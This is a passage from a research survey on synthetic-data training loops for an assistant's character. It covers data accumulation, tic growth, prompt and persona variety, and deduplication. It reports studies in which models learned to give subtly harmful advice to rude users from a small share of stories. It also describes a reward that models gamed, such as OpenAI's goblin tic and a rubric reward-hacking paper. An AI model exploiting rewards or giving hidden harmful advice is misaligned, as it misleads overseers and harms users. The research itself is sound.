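*Context Collapse* (2026) extends the contrast between keeping and replacing earlier data to inputs that change from round to round. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, found the same pattern when estimating the mean and spread of a bell curve. With no fresh real data, the error in the mean rose by 74% in their example and never came back down. Any fixed share of fresh real data eventually removes the error, but a small share takes impractically long. Halving the error requires 32 times as much data if 10% of each new batch is real, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if 1% is real.

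### Language-model experiments

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. In each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset as large as the original, and a new model trained either on that dataset alone or on all the data so far, including the original stories. The table gives the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

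| Model | 1st model | 4th, accumulate | 4th, replace | 10th, replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Accumulating data prevented the increase in every case, including at the low temperature, which did great damage when data was replaced. When the researchers replaced the data but enlarged each batch to match the size of the accumulated pool, the GPT-2 model reached 2.18 by the fourth round, which is between the other two results, as the regression model predicts.

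The small improvements under accumulation are harder to interpret because those models also trained for more steps. Four rounds is also a short test, and held-out loss is a poor measure of mannerisms. A model could open every story with the same phrase and still predict most of the remaining words well.

An average can hide the loss of less common features. In an experiment with pictures of faces, a generator trained on accumulated data still varied the main features of a face, but it seemed to stop producing glasses and other accessories. It could still reconstruct glasses in a photograph it was given, so it had not lost the ability to draw them. A character could similarly lose an occasional trait, such as dry humor in the right setting. In another set of image experiments, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found that generators increasingly copied their training pictures even when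 data accumulated.

### The dispute over model collapse

Researchers disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some include any increase in test loss, others only an increase without limit, and others the disappearance of rare data. In one earlier study, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids it.

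Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely in practice, though they expect some rare data to disappear. They argue that experiments that replace earlier data are unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. This objection is good for pretraining but much weaker for character training, where a developer can easily discard last month's self-written dialogues and generate new ones.

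They also know of no work linking the choice between replacing and accumulating data to any kind of collapse other than rising test loss. A spreading tic fits none of their eight definitions of collapse well. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention the amplification of a model's artifacts as a separate phenomenon but leave its causes to future work.

*Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues, seems at first to contradict the case for accumulation. In a simple version of its regression model, with many more examples than inputs, the test error is approximately

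σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data departs from the real one. More data shrink the first term but not the second, so any lasting share of flawed synthetic data leaves a permanent error. That error can be tiny, since a 1% share contributes only 0.0001c². But the synthetic share of an accumulating pool approaches 100%.

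Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof that error stops growing is compatible with Dohmatob and colleagues' proof that it does not fall to zero. For a character loop, the two results suggest that accumulation can limit further damage from random errors but will not repair a flaw already in the first self-written batch.

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study maximum likelihood estimation, the principle behind ordinary language-model training, which chooses the model that makes the training data most probable. They prove that keeping data from earlier rounds keeps every model close to the truth if the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and each batch is large enough. The required batch size grows only slowly with the number of rounds.

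Without smoothness, accumulation can fail almost immediately. Barzilai and Shamir construct a family of models in which the first model is nearly perfect, but the second has a constant chance of being badly wrong, however large the batches are. The first model occasionally produces a value outside the range of the real data. If one of these values enters the pool, the best-fitting second model puts a tall, narrow spike of probability on it and distorts everything else. Barzilai and Shamir call these examples artificial and argue that neural networks mostly meet their smoothness conditions, at least approximately. But fine-tuning on small datasets can still cause abrupt changes, as Roe and colleagues' seed models showed, so developers can't assume that an accumulating loop will always change gradually.

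### What accumulation does to a selected trait

The reassuring results above all concern random errors, which push a model in different directions from round to round, whereas a judge that favors a trait pushes the same way every time. In the regression model, adding a constant push to every self-written batch would shift the weights in proportion to 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which, unlike the sum of squares, has no upper limit. A tic grows even faster, because the judge has more chances to favor it as it becomes more common.

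The one-tic example makes it possible to estimate how much faster. As before, this is original arithmetic, not a published result. The pool starts with one batch at the same 2% tic rate, and the judge has the same 60% preference. In each round, a restarted model reproduces the pool's rate p exactly, and the developer adds one batch of winners from the pairwise comparisons, equal in size to the first, and no fresh human text. If the pool already holds n batches, its new rate is

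p + 0.2p(1 − p) / (n + 1)

The formula for replacement is the same without the division by n + 1.

| Rounds | Replace | Accumulate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 11% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 46% | 3.3% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | About 7% |

As long as the tic is rare, its rate under accumulation grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.2. Ten rounds of accumulation raise the rate about as much as two rounds of replacement, and 1,000 rounds raise it about as much as seven rounds of replacement. Few developers will run a character loop for even 100 rounds, so accumulation alone may be enough protection against a weakly favored tic.

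Accumulation protects less against a strong preference. If the judge prefers the text with the tic 80% of the time, the tic reaches 5.9% of the pool after ten rounds, compared with 82% under replacement. But if the judge picks the best of eight texts and always prefers the tic, the tic reaches 39% in three rounds.

Accumulation also leaves the tic's final rate unchanged. With a 20% human anchor in every new batch, the tic eventually settles at 7.7% whether earlier rounds are kept or replaced, because the pool stops changing only when new batches have the same rate as the old ones. Accumulation therefore determines how long the tic takes to reach its final rate, which is set by the anchor.

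No published experiment has tested these numbers on a persona trait, but the nearest evidence suggests that accumulation alone is not enough. In accumulating pools, Wang and colleagues found political drift and Kovač and colleagues found a loss of quality. Continual training may further weaken the effect of accumulation, since habits then also pass through the weights.

### Fixed budgets and growing batches

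If every model trains on the whole pool, each round takes more compute than the last. In the example above, ten rounds of accumulation require training on 65 batches in total, compared with 10 under replacement. The developer can avoid this by training each model on a fixed-size random sample from the pool.

In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this variant with two other ways of using data, in both language models and simpler statistical models. They reported that test loss under this variant worsened gradually rather than explosively. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers, later wrote that the loss "appears to stabilize" but that nobody had proved it.

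For a tic, sampling from the pool should preserve most of the benefit. A random sample has the same rate as the pool on average, so the expected growth hardly changes. The rate in any one model varies more, by about half a percentage point either way for a sample of 1,000 texts and a 2.9% tic. These chance differences mostly even out because each new batch is a small part of the pool. The developer has to sample from the whole pool, because keeping only the last few rounds would be close to replacing the data each round.

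Increasing the batch size each round has opposite effects on random errors and selected traits. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that larger batches limit random error, and *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that accumulation adds no further benefit when batches grow. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) prove something similar for the chains of Bayesian learners that Griffiths and Kalish studied. The original language can survive indefinitely if the data per learner grows with the logarithm of the number of learners.

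A selected tic spreads faster when batches are larger, because the newest text has more influence. If every batch is as large as the existing pool, the tic in the example reaches 5.0% after ten rounds instead of 2.9%, and it keeps growing exponentially. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note a similar problem in an earlier image study, where collapse seemed to occur only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the pool already held.

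Developers have a reason to make this mistake. *Spend Wisely* (2025) studied loops that train on reward-selected data and concluded that the best use of a fixed computing budget is to increase the amount of data exponentially from round to round. That advice is meant to maximize final performance, and if the judge rewards a tic, the tic would count as part of that performance.

### Old drafts of the character

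Keeping earlier data slows intended changes as well as unwanted ones. Suppose a developer has accumulated ten batches and then revises the constitution so that the assistant jokes less often. Even if every new text follows the revision, it takes ten more rounds for new texts to make up half of the pool, and 90 rounds for them to make up nine-tenths. If each batch replaced the previous one, the whole pool would follow the revision after one round.

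The delay is longer if the writing model only partly follows the new instruction. If unwanted jokes are half as common in each new batch as in the pool, replacement halves their rate every round, while accumulation takes about 30 rounds to halve it once.

If a developer changes the constitution but keeps data from earlier rounds, the model may train on contradictory answers to the same kind of question, with nothing in the text to show which constitution is current. The model will then probably answer in the old manner in some samples and the new one in others, which makes its character less consistent. This could happen if a developer kept one pool of data through a change like Anthropic's move from a list of traits to a long constitution.

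Self-reflections can conflict even if the constitution never changes. If a model invents new biographical details in each round, like those Maiya and colleagues' models produced, the pooled data from ten rounds may contain many incompatible life stories. Replacing the data each round would at least leave only the latest set. It seems sensible to keep ordinary conversations from every round and replace the autobiographical texts, or to check new autobiographies against a fixed list of facts.

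### Retiring data that no longer fits

The simplest remedy is to delete old data after a deliberate change to the constitution. The developer should then restart from the original weights, since a model in continual training would keep the old manner even after the deletion. But deletion also removes the protection against tics. In the one-tic example, keeping only the newest batch after round ten results in a tic rate of 5.0% after another ten rounds, compared with 3.3% if the whole pool is kept.

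Deleting selectively is therefore better. If a revision to the constitution changes only how the assistant jokes, most technical answers can stay. Selective deletion requires a record of each text's round, the constitution it followed, the model that wrote it and the prompt that produced it. A judge model could then search for conflicts with the new constitution, though it might also discard texts for unrelated reasons and so add another selection step.

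Another approach is to keep everything but give older rounds less weight. The optimal weights that He and colleagues derived assume a fixed target, so they do not cover a character that developers change on purpose. Any fixed rate of forgetting also makes tics grow exponentially again. If the newest batch always gets 10% of the weight and the rest of the pool shares 90%, the example tic reaches about 13% after 100 rounds instead of 4.5%. With half the weight on the newest batch, the tic takes over almost completely. Faster forgetting speeds up corrections and tics equally, so a developer might use it for a few rounds after a revision and then return to equal weights.

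Version labels would let a developer keep text from the old and new characters in the same pool. The developer would start every text with a marker for its constitution version and ask for the latest version when the model is in use. Minder and colleagues' markers suggest that a model can learn from labeled text. But two versions of one assistant are much more alike than an assistant and a web page, and the old manner could return if a user's prompt resembled an old label or the label was missing. As with a labeled anchor, the label might also keep early, tic-free text from restraining the latest version.

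In Chazelle and Wang's theory, learners who estimate a bell curve need much less data to preserve the original if their teachers are chosen at random. A developer could also draw on several teachers by having earlier models write part of each new batch, all following the current constitution. The batch would then contain no text written to an outdated specification, and some of it would come from models that had fewer rounds in which to acquire a tic.

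The studies of accumulation did not test deletion, weighting by round, version labels or writing with earlier models on an assistant's character. Deletion with a restart is the easiest remedy to reason about and to undo, provided that the developer archives the old files. Version labels need the most testing before use, including tests with prompts that have no label or an outdated one.

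## Varying the prompts, personas and scenes used for generation

Keeping earlier batches slows the growth of a verbal tic, but the contents of the next batch depend largely on the prompts. Maiya and colleagues generated 10,000 self-reflections from ten prompts, and a developer who wants more varied text can start by varying the prompts. There is good evidence that this makes the text more varied within a single round. Nobody has shown that it slows the growth of a trait over several rounds, and some kinds of variety introduce new traits.

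The developer lists the features that should vary: topics, kinds of user, formats, lengths, emotional tones and numbers of turns. A script draws combinations of these, and the model turns each combination into a scene and writes the conversation. The developer then measures separately how varied the conversations are in meaning and in wording, and adds scenes where coverage is thin.

### Why samples from one prompt repeat each other

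In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 major models 100 open-ended requests based on real chats and sampled 50 answers to each. They compared the answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. At a temperature of 2.0, with a sampling rule that screens out very unlikely words, 61% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and models sometimes repeated the same phrases even after a request was reworded.

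Part of that similarity comes from answering the same question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the repetition is real but smaller than it first seemed. A direct count of ideas is easier to interpret. Of 750 metaphors about time collected from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. People might favor the river too, and neither team had a reliable set of human answers for comparison.

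Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace some of the repetition to the preference data used in post-training. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness and found that people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful, where "typical" means more probable under a base model. Suppose this preference adds α times the log of that probability to an answer's reward, and β is the penalty for moving away from the base model. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

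(base model's probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

If the base model uses two equally good opening lines 60% and 40% of the time, setting γ = 3 raises the more common one to 77%. If a continual loop applied the same preference in each round, starting from the previous round's model, that line would reach 88% after the second round and 94% after the third.

A higher temperature reverses this sharpening in principle, but it acts on one word at a time, so it makes wrong words more likely along with fresh ideas. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that temperature changes the choice of words without influencing which concepts the model expresses. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by estimating the effective number of different answers among 128 samples, excluding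 low-quality ones. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 increased this number from 2.4 to about 3.4 for chat requests. For stories, it fell from 5.3 to 3.1 when the model chose each word from the ten most likely, and to 0.4 when it chose from the 20 most likely, because few of the stories were still good enough to count. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues also found that repetition persisted at high temperatures, and that the formatting markers in chat templates narrowed the output further.

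### Getting more variety from the same model

Geng and colleagues get more variety by making the random choices outside the model. The model first names the decisions that will shape a text, such as the setting and the narrator. It lists several options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. They repeat this for each remaining decision, with the model taking the earlier choices into account, and the model then writes a text that fits them all. The table gives the effective number of different answers for Claude Opus 4.8 with this method and with simpler versions of it.

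| How the plan came about | Chat | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random picks, each decision building on the last | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| Each decision made independently | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Model lists complete plans | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Model proposes each choice without a list | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| Model picks from its own lists | 5.3 | 6.8 |

One reason to choose users with a line of code, rather than asking a model to "pick a random user", is that code chooses far more evenly. In the bottom row, Claude's picks clustered around the middle of its own lists, which halved the variety on chat requests.

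Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which needs only a change of prompt. The developer asks for several answers, such as five, along with the probability of each, and can request only answers with a probability below 10%. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 math questions, and fine-tuned small models on worked solutions to them. Without this training, the small models' average accuracy was 32.8%. It was 30.6% when the questions came from single requests, which produced the most repetitive data, 34.3% when they came from lists of five, and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

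Later tests of verbalized sampling were less favorable. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers to simple questions when the prompt asked for a plain list of up to 100, and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. Geng and colleagues likewise found plain lists often beat the more elaborate older methods. *Creative Priming* (2026) found that verbalized sampling increased variety but lowered judged quality on two GPT models, with GPT-5.4's score falling from 89.7 to 85.2. Small models may be unable to do the task at all. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave every outcome a probability of zero in 46 of 100 tests.

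In a character loop, these methods are safer for writing scenes than the assistant's answers. Asking the assistant for improbable answers means asking it to depart from its usual manner, which could weaken the character as well as the tic.

### Personas change wording only a little

Another popular method is to tell the model to write as a particular person. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested this with 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas. Some personas were detailed, such as a PR manager with insights into press releases for influencers. Others were just "a PR manager". They measured repetition by compression ratio, which is how many times smaller the combined answers become when a file compressor shrinks them. A higher ratio means more repetition.

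Without a persona, DeepSeek-V3 had a ratio of 2.36, which fell to 2.30 with short personas and 2.27 with detailed ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, both kinds lowered the ratio from 2.77 to 2.71, while a length limit without a persona lowered it to 2.57. Llama also repeated long phrases across answers more often when it had a persona. A list of job titles therefore seems to work about as well as a bank of elaborate biographies, and the developer should vary length explicitly instead of relying on personas to do it.

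Personas are also a weak substitute for real users' requests. Kambhatla and colleagues found that two collections of persona-written instructions had compression ratios of 2.84 and 3.20, compared with 2.58 and 2.47 for two human-written collections (a higher ratio means less diverse text). The persona-written collections also scored worse on all the other diversity measures.

Embedding-based measures can overstate how much a persona diversifies a model's answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers went from occupying 44 dimensions of embedding space to 120, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers did fall, from 48% to about 35%.

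### A coverage grid for 1,200 conversations

A grid of every combination of features quickly becomes too large to fill. Eight topics, six kinds of user, four formats, three lengths, five tones and three conversation depths make 8,640 combinations, so 10,000 texts would average just over one each. Guaranteeing coverage of two features and drawing the others at random is more practical.

Suppose a developer wants 1,200 conversations on four topics with three emotional tones, which makes 12 combinations of 100 conversations each. For each conversation, a script also randomly picks a format, a length, a number of turns and one of six kinds of user. Each kind of user appears in about 200 conversations, or roughly 17 per combination. The model lists several specific situations that fit these choices, and the script picks one. Basing the situation on the earlier choices keeps some of the benefit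 that Geng and colleagues found in letting later choices build on earlier ones. The assistant's character description stays the same in every conversation.

The developer then removes near-duplicates and answers that break character, and counts what remains. Each cell in the made-up results below shows the number of conversations left, followed by the number of clearly different situations among them.

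| Topic | Calm user | Upset user | Hostile user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical help | 94 / 41 | 90 / 33 | 71 / 12 |
| Personal advice | 92 / 38 | 95 / 29 | 64 / 9 |
| Creative work | 96 / 22 | 85 / 24 | 58 / 14 |
| Factual questions | 97 / 52 | 88 / 31 | 73 / 11 |

The developer has 1,003 conversations and could fill every cell with 197 more. But the 266 hostile conversations cover only 46 situations, while the 379 calm ones cover 153. Sampling the same prompts again would mostly repeat those 46 situations, so the developer should write new hostile scenes instead, perhaps based on real complaints.

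A model can label the situation in each conversation to produce the second number. Average embedding similarity takes less compute, but it works better for comparing cells than as a fixed cutoff, since even clearly different ideas can score above 0.7. Wording needs a separate measure because the answers in a cell can cover 40 different situations and still all open with the same compliment. One option is the compression ratio, calculated on samples of equal length.

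Filling every cell equally also gives rare situations too much weight. If a third of the training conversations involve hostile users, the assistant may become guarded with everyone. The developer can fill the cells equally to check them, then train on a sample closer to real use.

### Varying the user or varying the assistant

"Varying the persona" can mean changing the simulated user while the assistant's character stays fixed, which shows the model how one character treats different people. It can also mean giving the assistant itself different personas, but this trains the model on several characters at once, which works against keeping its character consistent.

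For *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had models write 743,010 user profiles, drawing on lists of 177 countries, 599 regions within them and 575 occupations. Each profile describes a person's background and typing style, including punctuation, emoji and typos. Early profiles relied on stereotypes, such as Swiss watchmakers, so the researchers drew occupations independently of region.

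They then rewrote the user's messages in existing conversations to match a profile and regenerated the assistant's answers, which produced about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages. A judge model rated 96.6% of the rewritten messages as preserving the user's intent, though by a stricter standard only about three-quarters made exactly the same request. Rewriting made the style more varied when the original messages came from a model but somewhat less varied when they came from people, so developers who have real user messages may do better not to rewrite them.

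One experiment separates the effects of the user's persona from those of the assistant's. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, on 100,000 conversations, always with the same restyled user messages. The model that wrote the assistant's answers received either no persona, the user's profile, or the profile plus one of 12 response styles. The researchers left these instructions out of the training data. They tested the models on 300 requests, each written in 12 different users' voices. Each cell of the table gives the Llama result first, then the Apertus result.

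| Instructions for writing the answers | Median words | Replies with headers | Variety of style across users | Similarity of content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 497 / 666 | 72% / 75% | 0.187 / 0.185 | 0.827 / 0.824 |
| User's profile | 195 / 293 | 13% / 10% | 0.293 / 0.380 | 0.775 / 0.819 |
| Profile and assistant style | 210 / 299 | 8% / 7% | 0.313 / 0.275 | 0.777 / 0.818 |

The first row shows that varying the users does not, by itself, remove a habit of the assistant. The users wrote in many different styles, but the fine-tuned models still put headers in about three-quarters of their replies, compared with 6.5% for Meta's own chat version of Llama. The fine-tuned models inherited this habit from the models that wrote the training answers.

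Showing the user's profile to the model that wrote the answers removed most of the headers but also made the assistant's style depend more on who was asking. In a separate comparison, models trained on the PersonaFactory conversations matched users' emoji much more closely than models trained on the original ones (a correlation of 0.39, up from 0.13), while the content of their answers was just as stable. This may suit a warm character, but an assistant meant to be dry and formal should not adopt every user's emoji. For a character loop, it would make sense to use one fixed character description for every user, though Doan and colleagues did not test this. They found little benefit in also varying the assistant's style. A judge model rated the resulting answers as no better suited to users than answers written with the user's profile alone.

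A developer who changes the user's messages should also regenerate the answers. In one experiment, keeping the old answers lowered the fine-tuned model's score on an instruction-following test by 3.8 points.

### Traits absorbed from fictional characters

Scenes often include people other than the assistant, and a model can learn from them too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, on short synthetic stories about human characters. In each training example, a user asked for a story and the assistant replied with it. It then tested the assistant in ordinary chats unrelated to stories.

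In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories in which a knowledgeable character advises someone. In some stories, the person being advised becomes insulting, and the adviser responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice. With only 100 such stories (1.7% of the total), the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite user. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. Kimi K2.6 showed a similar pattern, though it sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users even without the training, apparently because it withdrew good advice when the user rejected it.

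The second experiment used a trait that the characters never mention. The helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they enjoyed or disliked the work. The researchers then asked Kimi K2.6 to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories about people who liked spreadsheets, 16% after stories about people who disliked them, and 43% after neutral stories. The preference extended to logic puzzles, which had not appeared in the stories. A filter that checks only what characters say would miss a trait like this.

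To compare how much different characters influence the assistant, the researchers next trained Kimi K2.6 on 4,000 stories with a helpful character and 4,000 with a contrasting one. When told not to do something, one character would start talking about bees and the other about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals to check that neither was easier to learn. When the contrasting character was dismissive, the assistant picked up the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When the contrasting character was a polite person seeking help, the rates were closer, at about 30% and 20%.

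When a system prompt told the assistant to be dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive character's less influential quirk instead. A trait from a minor character could therefore stay hidden in ordinary tests and appear when a user pushes the assistant out of its persona.

Even small background details affected the results. In another set of stories, the helpers differed only in the university named on their mugs, clothes or diplomas. GPT-4.1 showed the quirk associated with elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and the other quirk in 21.7%. University names also affected moral views. When characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first, 54.8% of the assistant's free-form answers took the same position. When the researchers assigned universities to the two sides at random, the figure was 27.5%.

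Those balanced stories still had a large effect on another measure, so a developer cannot assume that opposing personas cancel out. In choices between two charities, GPT-4.1 originally picked the one focused on the future 16.3% of the time, but it picked that one 69.2% of the time after the stories.

These experiments used one round of training on unusually repetitive stories. Mixing in ordinary chat data did not remove simple triggered behaviors, but a mixture resembling pretraining data made the transfer much weaker in a base model. Stories about AI characters did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about people.

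The figure of 100 harmful stories is the most useful one for a coverage grid, because each cell in the example above holds 100 stories. If the assistant becomes slightly spiteful in just one cell with hostile users, the model may learn to be spiteful whenever a user is rude, even though its average behavior looks fine. The developer should therefore check the assistant's character in each cell.

The choice of whose words to train on also matters. In the story experiments, the model trained on everything the characters said. Doan and colleagues trained only on the assistant's turns, so their models were not trained to write the users' messages. A developer can do the same with simulated users, however odd their personas are. Stories don't separate the assistant's words from everyone else's in this way, and in self-conversations both speakers closely resemble the assistant. In those formats,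 it is safer to vary the situation and give every helpful character the intended traits.

Varied situations can help one character generalize. The harmful-advice stories used 140 everyday situations, and the trait carried over to 12 new ones. The researchers did not test whether fewer situations would have worked as well. But a model that learned warmth only from diary entries might be warm mainly when writing diary entries, much as the misbehavior in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments appeared mainly in contexts that resembled the training data.

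### Does variety slow growth from round to round?

No published study appears to have varied the range of prompts in a training loop and measured how fast a trait grew. *SIGMA* (2026) studied repeated self-training, both with weights restarted each round and with weights carried over, but regenerated text from the same contexts every time. *Dynamic Context Evolution* addresses repetition within one large batch of synthetic data, which it explicitly distinguishes from model collapse over many rounds. The closest evidence comes from Kovač and colleagues, who found that more varied subjects in human text correlated with a smaller loss of quality.

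Gains in diversity within one round of generation may not carry over to the next. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's output more or less varied than its target data, depending on the model and the dataset.

The one-tic example suggests that variety would often only delay a tic's spread. Suppose a tic appears in 10% of diary entries and 1% of everything else. If the developer replaces a dataset of diary entries with equal numbers of 12 kinds of text, including diary entries, the tic's overall rate falls from 10% to 1.75%. But if training then spreads the tic evenly across all kinds of text, the judge still picks it 60% of the time, and each round's data replaces the last, the tic is back at 10% after ten rounds.

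Varying the scenes would do more to limit a tic if the judge scored answers containing it lower in some of them. Suppose that answers opening with a cheerful compliment win 60% of comparisons in casual chats but only 40% in conversations about grief. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each and the model uses the compliment equally often in both, the gains and losses cancel out and the compliment's rate stays constant. The model might instead learn to use the compliment only in casual chats, where its rate would keep rising. A developer could choose some scenes because a known tic would be out of place in them, and track the tic's rate in each kind of scene.

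The experiment proposed earlier for anchors could test this directly by comparing loops that use ten prompts with loops that use a coverage grid, instead of varying the anchor. Researchers should measure the tic and the intended trait on prompts that neither kind of loop used, because otherwise the grid loops would benefit from having seen more of the test situations.

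## Finding and thinning repeated phrases

Varying the scenes does not remove overused phrases from the answers, so a developer has to find those by counting. Editing or removing some of the texts that contain them then takes fairly little work, but it does not fix whatever made the model overuse them. OpenAI ran into this problem when its models kept mentioning goblins.

### How the goblins spread

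According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins first became visible in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither figure seemed alarming at the time.

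GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time the mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. That personality, called Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which implies that the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it.

The main cause was a reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. (That is a share of datasets, so a developer can't use it as the win rate in the threshold formula for anchors.)

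OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the prompt. Reusing the model's answers as training data gave the tic another way to spread. When OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words. OpenAI did not measure how much reusing the answers added to the spread.

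A controlled experiment supports the first part of this explanation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training models with a reward that deliberately favored certain wording. Models learned to exploit this reward on both datasets tested, though when they started varied a lot. Some models' scores fell little on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, so a developer who tracks only general quality could miss the problem.

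### Why the remedies can't be separated

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also gave Codex an instruction not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query," as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

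None of this shows how well filtering works. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses because OpenAI retired Nerdy, which changed the prompts the model received but not its weights. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. In Codex, the instruction hides whatever habit remains. For later training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, and it reported no results for either change alone. To separate their effects, it would have to train the same model with both changes, with each one alone, and with neither.

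Reports published after OpenAI's account are anecdotal. *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (TidBITS, 2026) lists eight goblin phrases from one long conversation about a presentation, including "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of failed attempts to get a goblin from single-turn chats. Both reports could be accurate if the tic appears mainly in long, informal conversations, where one mention of a goblin makes another more likely. A developer should therefore count phrases in multi-turn conversations as well as in single answers.

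### Four kinds of repetition

Repetition in a dataset takes several forms, and each needs a different tool.

| Kind | Example | How to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact duplicate | The same diary entry saved twice | Compare a short digital fingerprint of each whole text |
| Near-duplicate | Two diary entries that differ in a few words | MinHash |
| Repeated template | "You're not just X, you're Y" with different words each time | Search for the fixed words with gaps between them |
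| Overused phrase | "Little goblin" in answers about unrelated subjects | Compare phrase rates with human writing |

MinHash is a fast way to estimate how much two texts overlap. It splits each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity of two texts is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs that appear in either. Comparing every pair of texts directly would take too long, so MinHash gives each distinct run a pseudo-random number and keeps only the smallest number for each text. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their similarity. Repeating this with a hundred or more sets of numbers gives each text a short list, and the fraction of positions where two lists match is a good estimate of the texts' similarity.

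This method misses overused phrases because they make up so little of each text. Two 300-word answers contain 296 five-word runs each. If they share only one six-word phrase, they have 2 of 590 runs in common, a similarity of 0.3%. Deduplication programs typically flag texts that are around 80% similar or more. A single shared word such as "goblin" adds no matching runs.

Deduplication became popular as a way to deal with long copied passages rather than short repeated phrases. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a collection of web text. Models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorized passages about ten times less often. The search for repeated strings ignored any shorter than 50 tokens, which is longer than almost any tic. Deduplication is still a sensible first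 step for character data, because near-copies would distort the phrase counts.

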